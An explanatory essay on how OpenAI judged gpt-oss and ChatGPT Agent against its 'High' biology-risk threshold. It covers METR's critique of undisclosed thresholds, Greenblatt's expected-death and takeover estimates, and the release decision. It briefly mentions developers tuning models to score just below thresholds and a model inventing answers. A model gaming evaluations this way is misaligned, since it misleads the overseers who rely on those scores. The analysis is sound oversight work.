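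OpenAI treated the agent as High even though it scored below even the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA. The agent scored higher on that test than the other OpenAI models in the comparison, but it did no better than earlier models on the virology test. It was somewhat better than earlier models that were already on the cusp of High, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could together bring a model to High.

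The agent's main advantage was finding and combining information. SecureBio judged it roughly equal to o3 on tasks that didn't benefit much from consulting several sources, and better on tasks that did. On ten very hard biology questions that required thorough literature searches, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the result exaggerates the difference between the models.

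OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. The experts saw substantial potential for it to help people who already had laboratory experience, but they found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI can defend treating gpt-oss differently from the agent. The agent was more capable than o3, and gpt-oss was not, so a threshold between o3 and the agent would leave gpt-oss below it. But all three models were close in capability, and OpenAI had just argued that small differences between successive models should not be reassuring when the earlier ones are near the threshold.

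The precaution was also much less restrictive for OpenAI with the agent. The company could add safeguards and still sell the product, whereas treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant keeping its weights private. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak as saying that, despite the uncertainty, it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. That argument applies even more strongly to an open model. The contrast makes the exact threshold for High more important, though it doesn't show that OpenAI applied a lower standard to gpt-oss.

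Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with a closed model below the High threshold. A direct comparison with the agent would have helped readers see how far gpt-oss was from the nearest model above it. Comparing how well the two search across many sources would have been especially useful, since OpenAI had trained the biology version of gpt-oss on browsing tasks from Deep Research.

### The unpublished thresholds

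METR had asked OpenAI to set clear criteria for High, including which expert scores a model would have to exceed, and to explain them. OpenAI explained why it kept ProtocolQA, but otherwise replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors.

METR raised the matter again after the paper came out. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology. Pre-registering a threshold means recording it before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them. OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

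The mention of safeguards in OpenAI's first reply is puzzling, because safeguards don't help explain how capable a model has to be to reach High. High is a level of capability, and under its policy OpenAI assesses capability and safeguards in separate reports. Safeguards matter when the company judges the risk of a release, which is what Wallace and colleagues were discussing when they used almost the same words as the reply.

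OpenAI has published an indicative threshold for only one test, TroubleshootingBench. In the model card, it sets that threshold at the strong-expert score of 36.4%. Using strong-expert scores as the thresholds for the other tests would not fit the results. The released gpt-oss scored 68% on Biorisk Tacit Knowledge, above the strong-expert score of 63%, yet OpenAI says the model did not reach the indicative thresholds for High in any category.

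There are at least two ways to reconcile these statements. The threshold for Biorisk Tacit Knowledge may be higher than 63%, perhaps the expert panel's 80%, which the biology version missed by only 4.3 points. Or OpenAI may require a model to pass several tests before it considers the thresholds reached. In that case, the biology version may already have passed two of the four and fallen well short on the others. Which explanation is right affects how much to worry about the next open model.

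Relying only on fixed cut-offs has drawbacks. The tests are small and imperfect, and a strict cut-off on TroubleshootingBench could make the result depend on a single answer. Judgement can also make a company more cautious. A rule that a model must beat experts on ProtocolQA would have kept ChatGPT Agent out of the High category. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised OpenAI for not waiting for proof and, in its *Risky Business*, called this kind of precaution "essential for reducing risks" from emerging technologies.

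None of this is a reason to keep the thresholds secret, because OpenAI could publish them and still depart from them, as long as it explained why. Without them, outsiders can see that the company used its judgement, but not whether that made the standard stricter or looser. They can't work this out from the written definition of High either, because it doesn't specify how many novices a model would have to help, or how much it would have to raise their chance of success.

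Keeping thresholds secret doesn't remove the temptation for developers to train their models to score just below them, which a company may worry that publishing would encourage. Each developer already knows its own thresholds, so secrecy only makes the behaviour harder for outsiders to notice. Publishing a pass mark would also give an attacker very little information.

METR acknowledges that a developer can't set a threshold years in advance for a test that doesn't exist yet. That applies to TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI created for this study, and partly to ProtocolQA, which it corrected during the work. METR suggests that developers regularly update their thresholds and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. OpenAI could have done this for gpt-oss with little extra effort, since reviewers were already reading unpublished details under a nondisclosure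 agreement.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt did not think the tests ruled out High. He guessed there was a 25% chance that gpt-oss would, in retrospect, fit OpenAI's description of High, and a 35% chance that o3 would. He thought gpt-oss was nearly as capable as o3, and in an earlier post he had argued that no public test ruled out that models like o3 could substantially help with biological weapons. He also suspected that OpenAI's data filtering had done very little.

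Greenblatt's figures are one person's guesses, but they show how doubts about o3 carry over to gpt-oss. Assuming gpt-oss could be High only if o3 was too, the figures imply that if OpenAI was wrong about o3, there was about a 71% chance (25 ÷ 35) that it was also wrong about gpt-oss.

Greenblatt also estimated that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism. This figure is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. If the whole danger came from a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people, 2,000 expected deaths would mean a 1 in 15,000 chance that the release causes one.

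He gave no calculation for this figure, but in the earlier post he guessed that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year. Most of these would come from an increase of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year in the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19.

A 25% chance that gpt-oss is such a model would reduce the figure to 25,000 a year. His estimate of 2,000 is much lower, probably because people could already download similar models. He says the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer releasing such models, or if other developers were at least as careful.

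The largest uncertainty is how many people would try. One commenter on the earlier post pointed out that terrorists rarely seem to choose the most destructive methods available. Greenblatt agreed that this greatly reduces the risk, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities this low. He also thought one widely reported attack might inspire others. There is little evidence on either point, so the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

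Greenblatt tentatively supported the release, though the expected deaths made him reluctant to endorse it strongly. He worries most about people losing control of much more powerful future AI systems, and put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Open models let researchers outside the large companies retrain a capable model and examine its internal workings, which he thought could reduce that danger.

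The benefit is at least as hard to estimate as the harm. Another commenter on the earlier post said that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's large open models and preferred much smaller ones. That objection is weaker for gpt-oss, which runs on a single processor, but publishing a model's weights still doesn't guarantee much useful research.

A commenter on Greenblatt's assessment of gpt-oss thought he was taking its scores too seriously. The commenter said that OpenAI had tuned the model for well-known benchmarks, that it did worse than o4-mini and the largest Qwen models on private or unusual ones, and that it invented so many answers that it posed almost no risk. Greenblatt accepted that this was plausible, but replied that competing open models had probably had similar tuning.

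If the commenter was right, gpt-oss was further below High than its scores suggest. But the biology results don't fit the criticism very well. gpt-oss had its clearest lead over other open models on TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols were unpublished, and it also did better than DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's private tests. Frequent invented answers would be a real obstacle for a novice, but they wouldn't remove the danger completely.

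### Would a different result have stopped the release?

When Wallace and colleagues revised their abstract for the conference, they removed the statement that their results contributed to the release decision and said instead that they believed the net new harm was limited. They had already expressed a similar view near the end of the 2025 paper, where they wrote that they considered the marginal risk small because of both the model's absolute capability and how it compared with other open models. They did not say in either version how much the results mattered to OpenAI's leadership, so "contributed" could mean that the model had to pass the test or that the results were one reason among many.

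OpenAI postponed the release for safety reasons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman announced in July that the company needed more time to run safety tests and review "high-risk areas". He didn't know how long it would take. Aidan Clark, who led research on the open model, explained the high standard by saying, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI released the model about three weeks later than originally planned. The delay is evidence that the company took the tests seriously, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have cancelled the release after a bad result.

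OpenAI's written policy is clearer about a finding of High, which would have required safeguards that an open model mostly can't have. Wallace and colleagues seem to accept this. They write that small open models may eventually reach High and that continuing to release them safely will probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

Even then, the policy could have permitted a release, because the SAG only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make this criticism more broadly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The policy also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer has released a High model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully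 increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition would be hard to meet with an open model, because users can remove its refusals.

OpenAI voluntarily investigated whether gpt-oss was below High but still far more capable than any other open model. If it had been, the framework would not have prevented its release, so the decision would have been entirely up to OpenAI's leadership.
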